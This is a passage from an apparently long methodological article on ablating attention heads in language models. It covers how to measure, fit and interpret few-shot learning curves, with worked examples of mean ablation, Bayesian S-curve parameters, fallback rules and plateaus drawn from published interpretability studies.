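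For example, imagine a head whose output depends only on the number of examples and not on what they say. On average, it adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the right answer at two shots, 0.5 at ten and 2.0 at fifty. If effects on log-odds simply add up, different replacements would change the log-odds as follows:

| Shots | Zero | Two-shot average | Fifty-shot average | Matched average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
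| 2 | −0.1 | 0 | +1.9 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 50 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating with zeros or the two-shot average has a mild effect at two shots and a severe one at fifty, so the curve seems to rise more slowly. Ablating with the fifty-shot average raises the early part of the curve. Only the matched average, which uses a separate $c = m_n$ for each number of examples, leaves the curve unchanged.

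Li and Janson computed a separate average for each token position from 20,000 prompts. Few prompts reached the last positions, and an average over a single prompt would reveal that prompt, so they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. In a few-shot curve, this pooling would bring back the original problem at high shot counts, so collecting enough long prompts for every point is better.

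Crosbie and Shutova averaged head outputs over 500 samples of running text, each 3,000 tokens long, and cut the result to the length of the prompt. This implies a separate average for each position, but position 200 in running text doesn't correspond to position 200 in a list of labelled examples. An average for few-shot prompts should also match the token's role, such as the colon before the answer to the eighth example. Kapl and colleagues came close to this in their ten-shot tests, where they replaced a head's output with its average at the last token of ten-shot prompts from 29 other tasks. Using that same average in a zero-shot test would insert a signal typical of a prompt with ten examples.

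Position matching can hide heads that help the model. The head in the table does help, but the matched ablation makes it look useless because the head carries no information about the particular prompt. A head that signals how much evidence has accumulated would be missed in the same way. Running the ablation again with the zero-shot average at every point would reveal such a head, though that curve would also include the side effects.

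### Intervening at the examples or at the query

A head operates at every position in the prompt, but a researcher can ablate it at only some of them. Ablating it at the examples stops it from gathering evidence, such as which answer went with which input. Ablating it at the query, from the start of the new question to the last token before the answer, leaves that evidence in place but stops the head from using it. Ablating it at every position stops it from both gathering and using evidence.

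If ablating a head at the examples causes a deficit that grows with each shot, and ablating it at the query does nothing, the head probably helps extract information from each example. The opposite result would suggest that it retrieves or applies information other heads gathered. Ablating a group of heads may cause damage at both sites. If ablating the group everywhere causes a log-odds loss equal to the sum of the two separate losses, the sites probably contribute separately. If ablating everywhere is no worse than ablating at one site, they probably belong to the same route.

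These comparisons need care because the size of the intervention can change along the curve. Ablating at the examples replaces about 25 times as many activations at fifty shots as at two, and none at zero shots, while ablating at the query always replaces about the same number. One check is to ablate only at the first five examples and then add intact ones. If the first five have become useless, the model should do about as well at fifteen shots as it normally does at ten. If it does better than that, the damaged examples still help, perhaps by showing the format.

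The site can also differ between two measures in the same study. Kapl and colleagues ablated heads at every position on running text, but in their few-shot tests they ablated them only at the last position of the prompt and during generation. Their finding that function vector heads matter more for few-shot performance therefore concerns how the model uses evidence once it reaches the end of the prompt. Induction heads were not ablated at the examples, so they could still have contributed there.

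### Controls

Ablating the same number of random heads shows how much harm any ablation of that size would do. Layers differ in importance, so Crosbie and Shutova drew their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, in the same numbers. The control set should not contain weaker versions of the heads under study. Saanum and colleagues ablated heads whose activity revealed the current context with more than 85% accuracy, and excluded any head above 55% from the control set. Results also vary between random sets, so Kapl and colleagues used three sets for few-shot scores and 16 for the in-context learning score. For a learning curve, each random set should stay the same at every shot count.

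The zero-shot condition shows how much damage the intervention does before the model has any examples. Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of in-context learning as ten-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. When the task was to judge whether sentences are subjective, ablating 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. On a pronoun task, however, ablating 3% of InternLM2-20B's heads at random seemed to reduce the benefit more than ablating induction heads did, partly because the random ablation had raised zero-shot accuracy. The plot should therefore show the zero-shot score as a separate point.

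Zero-shot prompts are short, so they can't show whether an ablation makes the model worse at handling long prompts. For that, the researcher can replace the examples with unrelated text of the same length and keep the query. If $D_{\text{ex}}(n)$ is the log-odds lost with $n$ examples and $D_{\text{un}}(n)$ is the loss with the same length of unrelated text, then

$$D_{\text{ex}}(n) - D_{\text{un}}(n)$$

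estimates the damage to learning from the examples. This assumes that the two kinds of damage add up. The random heads should go through the same test, since they too may affect long prompts more than short ones.

Finally, the researcher should measure the whole curve again with increasing numbers of heads ablated. Kapl and colleagues tested seven ablation sizes, from 1% to 20% of the heads. When Crosbie and Shutova replaced meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar" on three language tasks, ablating 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced performance by around 20%, and ablating 3% reduced it no further. They concluded that the responsible heads were among the top 1%. But accuracy may have stopped falling because it had reached its floor, so the log-odds are worth checking too.

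The curve for a group of heads may also differ from the sum of its members' curves. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone.

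## Describing the change: ceiling, rate and offset

An ablation experiment produces two learning curves, one from the intact model and one from the ablated model. Fitting the same equation to both reduces each curve to a few numbers, including its ceiling (the level it approaches), its rate (the log-odds it gains per unit of evidence) and its offset (the log-odds before any example). A plateau corresponds to a lower ceiling, a slower rise to a lower rate, and a delayed start to a lower offset. Most of the equation comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who treated a language model as if it weighed evidence by Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new information.

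### Deriving the curve

Suppose that a model can either follow the task $T$ that the examples demonstrate or fall back on its default behaviour $T'$. After a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the two as

$$\log\frac{p(T\mid x)}{p(T'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(T)}{p(T')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x\mid T')} .$$

The first term on the right, $b$, is the log prior odds, which measure how strongly the model favors $T$ over $T'$ before it has seen any examples. The second term is the accumulated evidence, which measures how much more probable the examples are under $T$ than under $T'$. If the examples are independent and equally informative, each adds the same amount, so the evidence is proportional to the number of shots $N$.

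Real models usually gain less from later examples. To allow for this, Bigelow and colleagues assumed that the loss on the $n$th example, above the lowest loss the model will ever reach, falls as $B/n^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. Over $N$ examples this adds up to roughly

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{B}{n^a} \approx \frac{B}{1-a}\,N^{1-a} .$$

They let the evidence grow in the same way, as $kN^{1-a}$ with $k = B/(1-a)$. They took this from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), where $N$ counted training updates instead of examples. This power law is an assumption added to Bayes' rule, and an ideal learner with independent examples would have $a = 0$.

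Converting the log-odds to a probability gives $s(N) = \sigma(b + kN^{1-a})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Bigelow and colleagues equated $s$ with the probability of the right answer. But a model can guess correctly without having picked up the task, and it can make mistakes after picking it up. If the right answer has probability $c$ under the default behaviour and $A$ under the task, its overall probability is $(1-s)c + sA$, or

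$$P(N) = c + (A-c)\,\sigma(b + kN^{1-a}) .$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $P(N)$ is the probability of the right answer after $N$ shots.
- $c$ is the floor and $A$ is the ceiling.
- $b$ is the offset. The zero-shot score is $c + (A-c)\,\sigma(b)$, so it lies above the floor.
- $k$ is the rate, where one unit of evidence is one unit of $N^{1-a}$.
- $a$ sets how quickly the returns diminish. At $a = 0.5$, the model needs four times as many shots to double its evidence.

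The curve is halfway between floor and ceiling when $\sigma$ equals one half, which happens when $b + kN^{1-a} = 0$. The half-rise point is therefore

$$N_{1/2} = \left(-\frac{b}{k}\right)^{1/(1-a)} .$$

This requires a negative offset and a positive rate. If $b$ is positive, the model is already past the halfway level with no examples.

### Three ablations with the same score at 16 shots

Take an intact model with $c = 0$, $A = 1$, $a = 0.5$, $b = -4$ and $k = 1$. At 16 shots the evidence is $\sqrt{16} = 4$, which exactly cancels the offset, so the model scores 0.50. Now suppose that one ablation halves $k$, another lowers $b$ to −6, and another lowers $A$ to 0.24:

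| Shots | Intact | Half the rate | Lower offset | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 144 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Testing only at 16 shots would show the same drop for all three models, from 0.50 to 0.12. By 64 shots, the model with the lower offset has nearly caught up, the one with half the rate is at 0.50, and the one with the lower ceiling has stopped improving.

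Halving the rate moves the half-rise point from 16 shots to 64. Lowering the offset instead moves it to 36. Lowering the ceiling leaves it at 16, because the model reaches half of the lower ceiling after the same number of shots.

### The same curves on log-odds axes

With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the log-odds of $P$ are simply $b + kN^{1-a}$. Plotted against $N^{1-a}$, which is $\sqrt{N}$ in this example, they form a straight line with intercept $b$ and slope $k$:

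| Shots | $\sqrt{N}$ | Intact | Half the rate | Lower offset | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −6 | −5.4 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2.0 |
| 36 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −1.2 |
| 144 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 6 | −1.2 |

With the lower offset, the line runs parallel to the intact one, 2 below it. With half the rate, the line starts at −4, as the intact one does, and then diverges from it. With the lower ceiling, the line starts out nearly parallel to the intact one and then levels off at $\log(0.24/0.76)$, or about −1.15.

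The gap between the intact and ablated curves widens both when the ablated curve rises more slowly (a lower rate) and when it plateaus (a lower ceiling). To tell which has happened, one has to check whether the ablated curve is still rising.

The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how a change looks. Many plots show shots on a logarithmic scale, where halving the rate in this example shifts the whole curve right by a factor of four, because $\tfrac12\sqrt{N} = \sqrt{N/4}$. A slower rise then looks like a delayed start. A lower offset delays the curve by a constant amount only on a $\sqrt{N}$ axis. On a linear axis, the delay grows with the number of shots, so the ablated model needs 20 extra shots to match the intact model's score at 16 and 36 extra to match its score at 64.

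If the floor $c$ and ceiling $A$ differ from 0 and 1, plotting $\log\frac{P-c}{A-P}$ restores the straight line. This works only if $c$ and $A$ are right, and errors in them matter most where the curve is close to either limit.

### Measuring the damage in shots

The difference between two curves can also be measured horizontally, in shots. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, valued a written task description by the number of additional examples a model would need to reach the same error without it. For an ablation, the corresponding number is how many extra shots the ablated model needs to match the intact one. At the intact model's half-rise point, this number is 48 for the halved rate and 20 for the lower offset. It is undefined for the lower ceiling, because no number of shots will bring that model to 0.50.

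This measure avoids some distortions of scale, since two curves that match in probability also match in log-odds. But it becomes unstable where the intact curve is nearly flat. At 144 shots, the model with the lower offset scores 0.9975, which the intact model reaches at 100 shots. If sampling error lowered that score to 0.995, the matching point would drop to 86 shots.

Nguyen and colleagues also show that the same change in prior beliefs can be worth very different numbers of examples depending on how many the learner has already seen. They calculated how much two task descriptions would help an ideal Bayesian learner solve a regression problem with five unknowns. One description was precise but had a 10% chance of being about the wrong task, and the other was vague but always about the right task. Each was worth about 4.7 examples before the learner had seen any. After 100 examples, the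 precise description was worth 83.5 and the vague one 0.45. In the curve equation, the delay from a change in $b$ can only stay constant or grow, so a change in $b$ couldn't reproduce the shrinking value of the vague description. A single offset is therefore a simplification when the model is choosing among many possible tasks.

### When the parameters cannot be told apart

The three ablations are easy to tell apart in the tables because the curves have no noise and extend to 144 shots. When a curve is measured at only a few low shot counts, quite different parameters can fit it equally well.

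While a curve is still near its floor, the ceiling and the offset have almost the same effect. For very negative $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $e^z$, so

$$P(N) \approx c + (A-c)\,e^{b}\,e^{kN^{1-a}} .$$

The data then determine the product $(A-c)\,e^b$ but not $A$ and $b$ separately. Lowering the ceiling to 0.24 has nearly the same effect as lowering the offset by 1.43. At four shots the two versions score 0.029 and 0.031, a difference far smaller than the sampling error of about 0.017 in an accuracy measured on 100 prompts, but at 64 shots they would score 0.24 and 0.93.

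*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in forecasts of epidemics and oil production. Early data on an S-shaped curve constrain its growth rate but hardly its ceiling or midpoint. In the paper's logistic fits to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint fell near the date of each forecast until the epidemic reached its true midpoint. If a few-shot experiment stops too early, the fitted half-rise point may likewise fall near the largest shot count tested.

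They also constructed S-curves with ceilings from 0.5 to 5 that coincide exactly until they approach those ceilings, so even perfect early data could not separate them. A restrictive formula can still produce a narrow estimate of the ceiling, but the precision comes from the formula. Even when the formula is correct, early data may not be enough to estimate the ceiling precisely. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), estimating the ceiling of a logistic growth curve from early and middle times gave an extremely wide confidence region.

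Over a narrow range of shots, changes in $b$ and $k$ can also offset a different $a$. The intact curve in the example has $a = 0.5$, $b = -4$ and $k = 1$. A curve with $a = 0.3$, $b = -2.90$ and $k = 0.40$ passes through the same points at 8 and 32 shots and differs by only 0.02 at 16. Anyone who fitted these nearly identical curves separately might conclude that the rate had fallen by more than half. The values of $k$ are comparable only if $a$ is the same, because $a$ defines the unit of evidence.

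As $a$ approaches 1, $b$ and $k$ can become extreme together. In that limit $kN^{1-a}$ is approximately $k + k(1-a)\log N$, so $k$ has to be large for the curve to rise at all, and $b$ has to be very negative to cancel the constant $k$. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) also got an extreme offset, possibly for a different reason, when they fitted the equation with a floor and ceiling to Llama-3.1-8B. In one condition, their baseline offset stopped at −15, the lowest value they had allowed, so it doesn't measure the true offset. They note that this may have biased the related estimates.

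Some ambiguities remain no matter how much data is collected. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) gives the example of a growing cell population with a birth rate, a death rate and a carrying capacity, where population counts can determine only two combinations of the three. A flat learning curve is similarly ambiguous. If an ablated model stays at the floor at every shot count, a ceiling equal to the floor, a rate of zero or an extremely low offset would each fit the curve.

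It helps to measure some parameters separately. Kowalyshyn and colleagues set the floor from contexts of up to 100 tokens instead of fitting it with the other parameters. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) removed the offset by measuring how far each model's log-odds had moved from its belief before any evidence. Doing the same in an ablation makes parallel lines coincide, while lines with different slopes still fan out. It also adds any error in the zero-shot measurement to every later point, so the zero-shot condition needs plenty of prompts. A higher rate isn't always better. In that study, the model that responded most to the evidence also made the least accurate probability forecasts.

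### Power laws and Bayesian scaling laws

The main alternative to an S-curve is a power law for the error,

$$E(N) = G N^{-r} + E_\infty ,$$

where $G$ sets the size of the reducible error, $r$ how fast it falls, and $E_\infty$ the error that remains after unlimited examples. Without $E_\infty$, this is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fitted that simpler version and reported the slope as a percentage change in error per doubling of the number of examples, −5.9% in one case. This is easy to interpret, but the fit leaves out zero shots, which have no place on a logarithmic axis. A power law also falls fastest at the beginning, so it can't describe a delayed start. And if the true curve levels off, leaving out $E_\infty$ makes a plateau look like a shallower slope, which a reader could mistake for slower learning.

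A power law may also come from the mix of items in a test rather than from how the model learns any one of them. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that if a learner masters situations as it meets them, the share it hasn't mastered falls exponentially when all situations are equally common, but as a power law when a few are common and many are rare. The paper measures this share against the number of training samples, but an average over few-shot items of varying difficulty could behave similarly.

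Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from Bayes' rule before Bigelow and colleagues did. For a task and one alternative, the probability of the right answer is

$$P(N) = w\,p_+ + (1-w)\,p_- , \qquad w = \frac{\rho_+\,p_+^{KN}}{\rho_+\,p_+^{KN} + \rho_-\,p_-^{KN}} .$$

Here $w$ is the probability of the task after $N$ examples, $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the prior probabilities of the task and the alternative, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities each gives to a correct example. The coefficient $K$ lets one example count as more or less than one Bayesian update. Rearranging the formula gives the S-curve above with $a = 0$, $c = p_-$, $A = p_+$, and

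$$b = \log\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}, \qquad k = K\log\frac{p_+}{p_-} .$$

The expression for the rate includes the ceiling, so an ablation that makes the model worse at carrying out the task would also slow the rise, unless $K$ changed to compensate. This is because each correct example is weaker evidence for a task the model performs badly. A fall in both $A$ and $k$ may therefore have a single cause.

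Arora and colleagues tested their law on small transformers trained on artificial text, drawn in equal proportions from five random processes. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the equal proportions, and longer examples produced a higher $K$. In this controlled setting, the parameters corresponded to known properties of the data.

Later work has weakened the case for taking the Bayesian interpretation of large language models literally. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to update stated probabilities as evidence arrived, and found that they generally violated Bayes' rule unless they could reason first. With reasoning, and with code execution for the hardest problems, the models came close to the correct probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues also found that most language models matched a Bayesian predictor closely only with reasoning enabled,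 although small transformers trained on the regression problem itself came close without it.

Filbry and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that language models weight examples by position, and an account that finds the models Bayesian only on average over different orders. The equation does not include order, so if an ablation made a model rely more on recent examples, this might appear in the fit as a higher $a$ or a lower $k$. Shuffling the examples and repeating the measurement would show how much of the change depends on position.

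### Comparing fits on held-out shot counts

A close fit to all of the points is weak evidence for a particular equation. Arora and colleagues fitted several laws to the learning curves of their small transformers, first using all the points and then using only the first 5% to predict the rest. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average observed probability:

| Law | Error, fitted to all points | Error, predicting the last 95% |
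|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Power law that also levels off at low $N$ | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic curve in $\log N$ | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian law with more free parameters | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

The laws fitted the full curves almost equally well, but their predictions differed widely, and the Bayesian law predicted best. Its more flexible version fitted the full curves slightly better but predicted worst, which suggests that its extra parameters had fitted noise. On seven instruction-tuned language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most of the differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

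The result also depends on what the researcher holds out. Bigelow and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed probabilities, but they held out steering strengths, not shot counts. Their fits used data from the full range of shots, so the correlation doesn't show how well the equation would predict performance at 128 shots from data on only the first 16.

A close fit may also be partly due to averaging. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked AI agents as they learned from an environment over 12 hours and found that a logistic curve in the logarithm of time fitted better than the other common S-curves it tried. The fit improved as the average covered more tasks.

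The simplest way to compare intact and ablated curves is to fit both together with the same $a$ and $c$. Separate versions of the fit let only the ceiling, only the rate or only the offset differ between the curves, and further versions let two or all three differ. Each version then predicts the curves at shot counts it was not fitted to.

Leaving out one shot count at a time is an easy test, because the neighbouring points nearly determine the missing one. Leaving out all the highest shot counts is a harder and more informative test, because the three explanations diverge most there. But if the remaining points don't extend past the middle of the curve, every version may predict badly.

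Kowalyshyn and colleagues instead compared two of their models using AIC and BIC, scores that penalize a model for each additional parameter. These scores are usually calculated as if the data points were independent. When each prompt adds examples to the previous one, errors at neighbouring shot counts tend to be correlated, so the scores can favour models with too many parameters. Resampling whole prompts, with all their shot counts, and refitting each time gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. If the fits show a changed rate in some resamples and a changed offset in others, the data aren't enough to determine which one the damage affected.

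### From parameters to circuits

A fitted parameter summarizes behaviour, and different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words that traced random walks through one of two networks, a 4-by-4 grid with 24 connections or a ring with 16. The model had to predict a word connected to the current one. The fitted offset was lower for the grid, which they interpreted as the model requiring more evidence for a more complex structure. They argued that induction heads alone would not produce this bias towards simpler structures. They also mixed the two kinds of walk in one prompt and found that the grid's half-rise point came later as the share of ring walks increased. But copying earlier transitions would also delay the half-rise point, because a prompt with a larger share of ring walks must be longer to contain the same number of grid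 steps.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, ablated heads in the same model on the grid task. Zeroing the outputs of the top four induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.60, while zeroing those of 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Arditi concludes that induction circuits explain the model's performance well. Kowalyshyn and colleagues, who also used patching and steering, conclude that copying operates alongside a representation of the network's overall structure. The fitted offset can't be used to choose between these accounts because it describes only when the curve rises.

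A change in a parameter after an ablation can also have more than one cause. The rate could fall because the model extracts less evidence from each example or because it uses less of that evidence at the query. The offset could fall because the model's bias toward the task is weaker or because the replacement activation pushes the model toward some other answer at every shot count.

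## Reading a plateau

At least four things can make an ablated model's curve level off below the intact model's ceiling:

- The ablation has removed the only route to the answer, so the model guesses.
- A weaker route remains, which learns from the examples but has a lower ceiling.
- The model falls back on a simpler rule that is right some of the time.
- The ablation has damaged the model's output generally, including on tasks that need no examples.

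More than one of these can be true at once, but each pair makes different predictions about something a researcher can measure:

| Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|
| No route, or a weaker route | Log-odds at increasing shot counts. They rise at first if a weaker route remains and stay flat if none does. |
| No route, or a simpler rule | The wrong answers. Guesses scatter, while a rule produces particular errors. |
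| No route, or general damage | Tasks that need no examples. General damage lowers these scores too. |
| A weaker route, or a simpler rule | Questions the rule gets wrong. A weaker route still gets some of them right. |
| A weaker route, or general damage | Prompts with unrelated text in place of the examples. General damage causes a deficit here as well. |
| A simpler rule, or general damage | Questions the rule gets right. A model using the rule keeps answering them correctly, and a damaged one doesn't. |

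Almost any large ablation causes general damage, so this explanation is worth ruling out early. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed the top induction head in small models and measured how well they still copied from context. In three of the models, the effect stood out clearly from the effects of zeroing 24 random heads. But zeroing the multilayer perceptron in the same layer did as much harm or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the perceptron and by 1.41 without the head. A large fall in copying therefore doesn't show that the zeroed component is specialized for copying.

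### Nested sequences in the Qwen2.5 models

Saanum and colleagues measured accuracy along the whole sequence with all induction heads zeroed, so their results are learning curves under ablation. Their simpler sequences used eight random tokens arranged in four fixed orders, called chunks. Each chunk appeared eight times, and the 32 occurrences were in random order. Every chunk contained the same eight tokens, but a given token usually had a different successor in each, so the model had to work out which chunk it was in to predict the next token.

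The 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance, but zeroing the same number of other heads had small or negligible effects, so the number of missing heads can't explain the drop. These two models probably had no other way to get the answer. Induction heads may matter more than random ones for other reasons, so testing the models on text without repeated patterns would be a stronger check for general damage.

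The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance, so either a weaker route remained or the model was using a simpler rule. The study's other ablation suggests what such a rule might be.

Saanum and colleagues looked for heads whose output showed whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one, and called them context-matching heads. One of them is the head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that attends one token back. When it was removed, an induction head in the next layer attended mostly to successors, but to ones from the wrong chunks. This test used shorter sequences, in which picking a successor at random would give the right chunk 33% of the time.

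A sentence that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco poses the same problem. When "San" appears again, an induction head that ignores the wider context will attend about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". Saanum and colleagues found a head in an early layer that did this, and one in a later layer that favoured the right city.

The induction head still attended to successors after the researchers removed the head that attends one token back, although on the standard account of induction it should have stopped entirely. The remaining attention suggests that other heads supply the same information, which joint ablation could test. This experiment measured attention, not the model's predictions. However, removing all the context-matching heads sharply reduced prediction accuracy in all three models, while removing the same number of other heads reduced it much less. Results were similar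 in four models from other families and generations.

### Comparing the height with a candidate rule

If a model can find successors but can't tell the chunks apart, its accuracy should level off at a predictable height. Suppose it always predicts the most common successor so far. For a given token, let $M$ be the largest number of chunks in which it has the same successor. With $P$ chunks of $V$ tokens, each token has a successor inside its own chunk in $P(V-1)/V$ chunks on average, because it sometimes comes last. Once the chunks have appeared about equally often, the expected accuracy inside a chunk is

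$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[M]}{P(V-1)/V} .$$

For eight tokens and four chunks, random orders give $\mathbb{E}[M] \approx 1.57$, so the accuracy is $1.57/3.5$, or about 45%.

Models that follow other rules would plateau at other heights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes small transformers that began training by guessing uniformly, then used the frequencies of single tokens, and then the frequencies of pairs. These rules appeared during training, not after ablation, but an ablated model might plausibly fall back on one of them. In these sequences every token is equally common, so using single-token frequencies is no better than guessing uniformly.

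A less obvious rule is to guess among the tokens that have not yet appeared in the current chunk. This requires knowing where the chunk began, but not which token follows which. Its accuracy rises through the chunk from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on up to 1, for an average of 37%.

The study's more complex sequences used four tokens in four chunks, and arranged the chunks in larger repeating patterns. The rules would score approximately as follows on tokens inside a chunk:

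| Rule | Eight tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Guess among all the tokens | 12.5% | 25% |
| Guess among tokens not yet used in the chunk | 37% | 61% |
| Predict the most common successor | 45% | 60% |

With four tokens, a plateau at 60% would fit either of the last two rules. With eight tokens, the plateaus for the two rules differ by 8 percentage points. Saanum and colleagues averaged over 32 sequences, so the standard error at a single position is about 9 points, which is too large to tell the rules apart. Pooling the positions on the flat part of the curve would make the error much smaller.

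Changing the task makes the rules easier to tell apart. With two chunks of eight tokens instead of four, the successor rule should score a little over 60%, while the unused-token rule should stay at 37%. A plateau that moves as the successor rule predicts is much better evidence for that rule than a match at one height. Saanum and colleagues did not compare the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy with rules of this kind, so it is still unclear what the model was doing without its induction heads.

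Accuracy should climb over the first few chunks before it reaches such a plateau, because the successor rule can't work until tokens have recurred. That early rise would be in-context learning, but the model wouldn't be learning the chunks.

### Off-by-one addition

A fallback rule is easier to identify when it gives a recognizable wrong answer. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that has picked up the pattern answers 7, and one doing ordinary addition answers 6. Gemma-2 9B's accuracy on single-digit problems was 33% with four examples and 86% with 16.

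They traced the extra step to heads in the later layers. As the model reads each example, it appears to compute the ordinary sum first. Some heads then detect that the printed answer differs from this sum. At the final equals sign, six other heads attend to the earlier answers and increase the prediction by one.

Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of those six heads with their outputs on a matching prompt with correct sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Setting the original six heads' outputs to zero gave the same result as replacing them, so the switch to ordinary addition probably wasn't caused by information about ordinary addition in the replacement values.

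The intervention removed the route that adds one and left ordinary addition intact, since general damage would not produce correct sums in every case. "No route" and "a simpler rule" are therefore both true here.

Ye and colleagues ran this ablation only with 16 examples. Their curves over different numbers of examples, including those in the appendices, are for intact models. The flat curve is therefore an inference. An accuracy of 0 doesn't show how much more probability the model gave to 6 than to 7, and that gap may have been shrinking with each example. Recording the log-odds of 7 against 6 with zero to 32 examples would show whether the ablated model had stopped learning or had a delayed start.

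They also tested base-8 addition, with 32 examples. Here the fallback rule of adding in base 10 is sometimes right, because both bases give the same answer when nothing carries. For example, 60+16 is 76 in both. Nothing carries in 36 of the 64 possible pairs of last digits, so a model that ignored the examples and added in base 10 could score above 50%, and its flat curve might look like partial learning.

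Sorting the problems by whether the base-10 answer is correct reveals the fallback. Ye and colleagues tested 100 problems without a carry and 100 of each of two kinds with a carry. With the six heads ablated, the model gave the base-10 answer to all 300. Its accuracy on the problems without a carry rose from 93% to 100%, because the intact model sometimes made an unnecessary adjustment. On the two kinds with a carry, accuracy fell from 16% and 14% to 0%, so an average over all the problems would hide both changes.

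On two other tasks, the model kept some accuracy that the fallback rule could not explain. One was a Caesar cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later. Repeating the original letter is always wrong, yet the model still scored 36% without the six heads. The other used multiple-choice questions whose answers move one letter along, so that B becomes C. The model scored 12% on these after the ablation, but ordinary answering should score only about 3%, because the model answers about 90% of the original questions correctly and a wrong letter would match the shifted answer about a third of the time.

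Both results suggest that a weaker route remained. When Ye and colleagues ablated three more heads, which had little effect on off-by-one addition, accuracy fell to 0 on the cipher and nearly to 0 on the questions. Each score was measured at only one number of examples, so with more examples, the cipher score under the six-head ablation might level off at 36% or keep rising.

### Recognizing the task without learning the mapping

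In classification tasks, models commonly fall back on recognizing the task without learning which label goes with which input. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognizing the task from learning the mapping by changing the prompts and leaving the models intact. In one condition, the examples had random labels, so the model could recognize only the task and its labels. In another, arbitrary symbols replaced the labels and the prompt had no instructions, so the model had to learn the mapping from the examples.

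Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed largely flat as the number of examples increased, and larger models did no better. Accuracy was still well above the random baseline, which the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 beat by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, accuracy rose with more examples in large models but hardly changed in small ones. At 16 examples, two of the largest models did as well with symbols as with ordinary labels.

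Researchers can compare an ablated model's plateau with the measured height of the random-label curve, even when they can't calculate the expected height. If removing some heads makes the ordinary curve level off at about that height, the model has probably stopped learning the mapping but still recognizes the task. If so, the ablated model should also stay near chance in the symbol condition, however many examples it gets.

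*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* looked for the heads responsible for each ability by scoring whether a head's output favoured the task's labels as a group (label recognition) or the right label over the wrong ones (task learning). With eight examples, ablating the top 3% of label-recognition heads in Llama-3-8B cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of task-learning heads lowered that share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%, towards the 40.5% expected from guessing among the labels.

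If ablating the task-learning heads takes a model down to guessing, its plateau is lower than Pan and colleagues' results would suggest. Their models did better than guessing with random labels because they could use associations from pretraining, such as "great" usually being positive. The ablated heads must therefore also help the model use these associations. A plateau at the random-label height and a plateau at guessing mean different things, although both could count as a loss of task learning.

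Recording valid labels separately from accuracy also helps identify general damage. When the study scrambled the letters in the example texts, leaving nothing to learn from them, ablating the task-learning heads barely mattered, while ablating the recognition heads was still very harmful. General damage to the output would not depend on the prompt in this way.

Ablating induction heads looked much like ablating recognition heads, in that most of the lost accuracy came from answers outside the label set. This may be partly because the study identified induction heads by how much they attended to the labels in the examples. All of these ablations used eight examples, so they show how far accuracy fell but not whether it would have stayed at that level with more examples.

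### When the added examples are wrong

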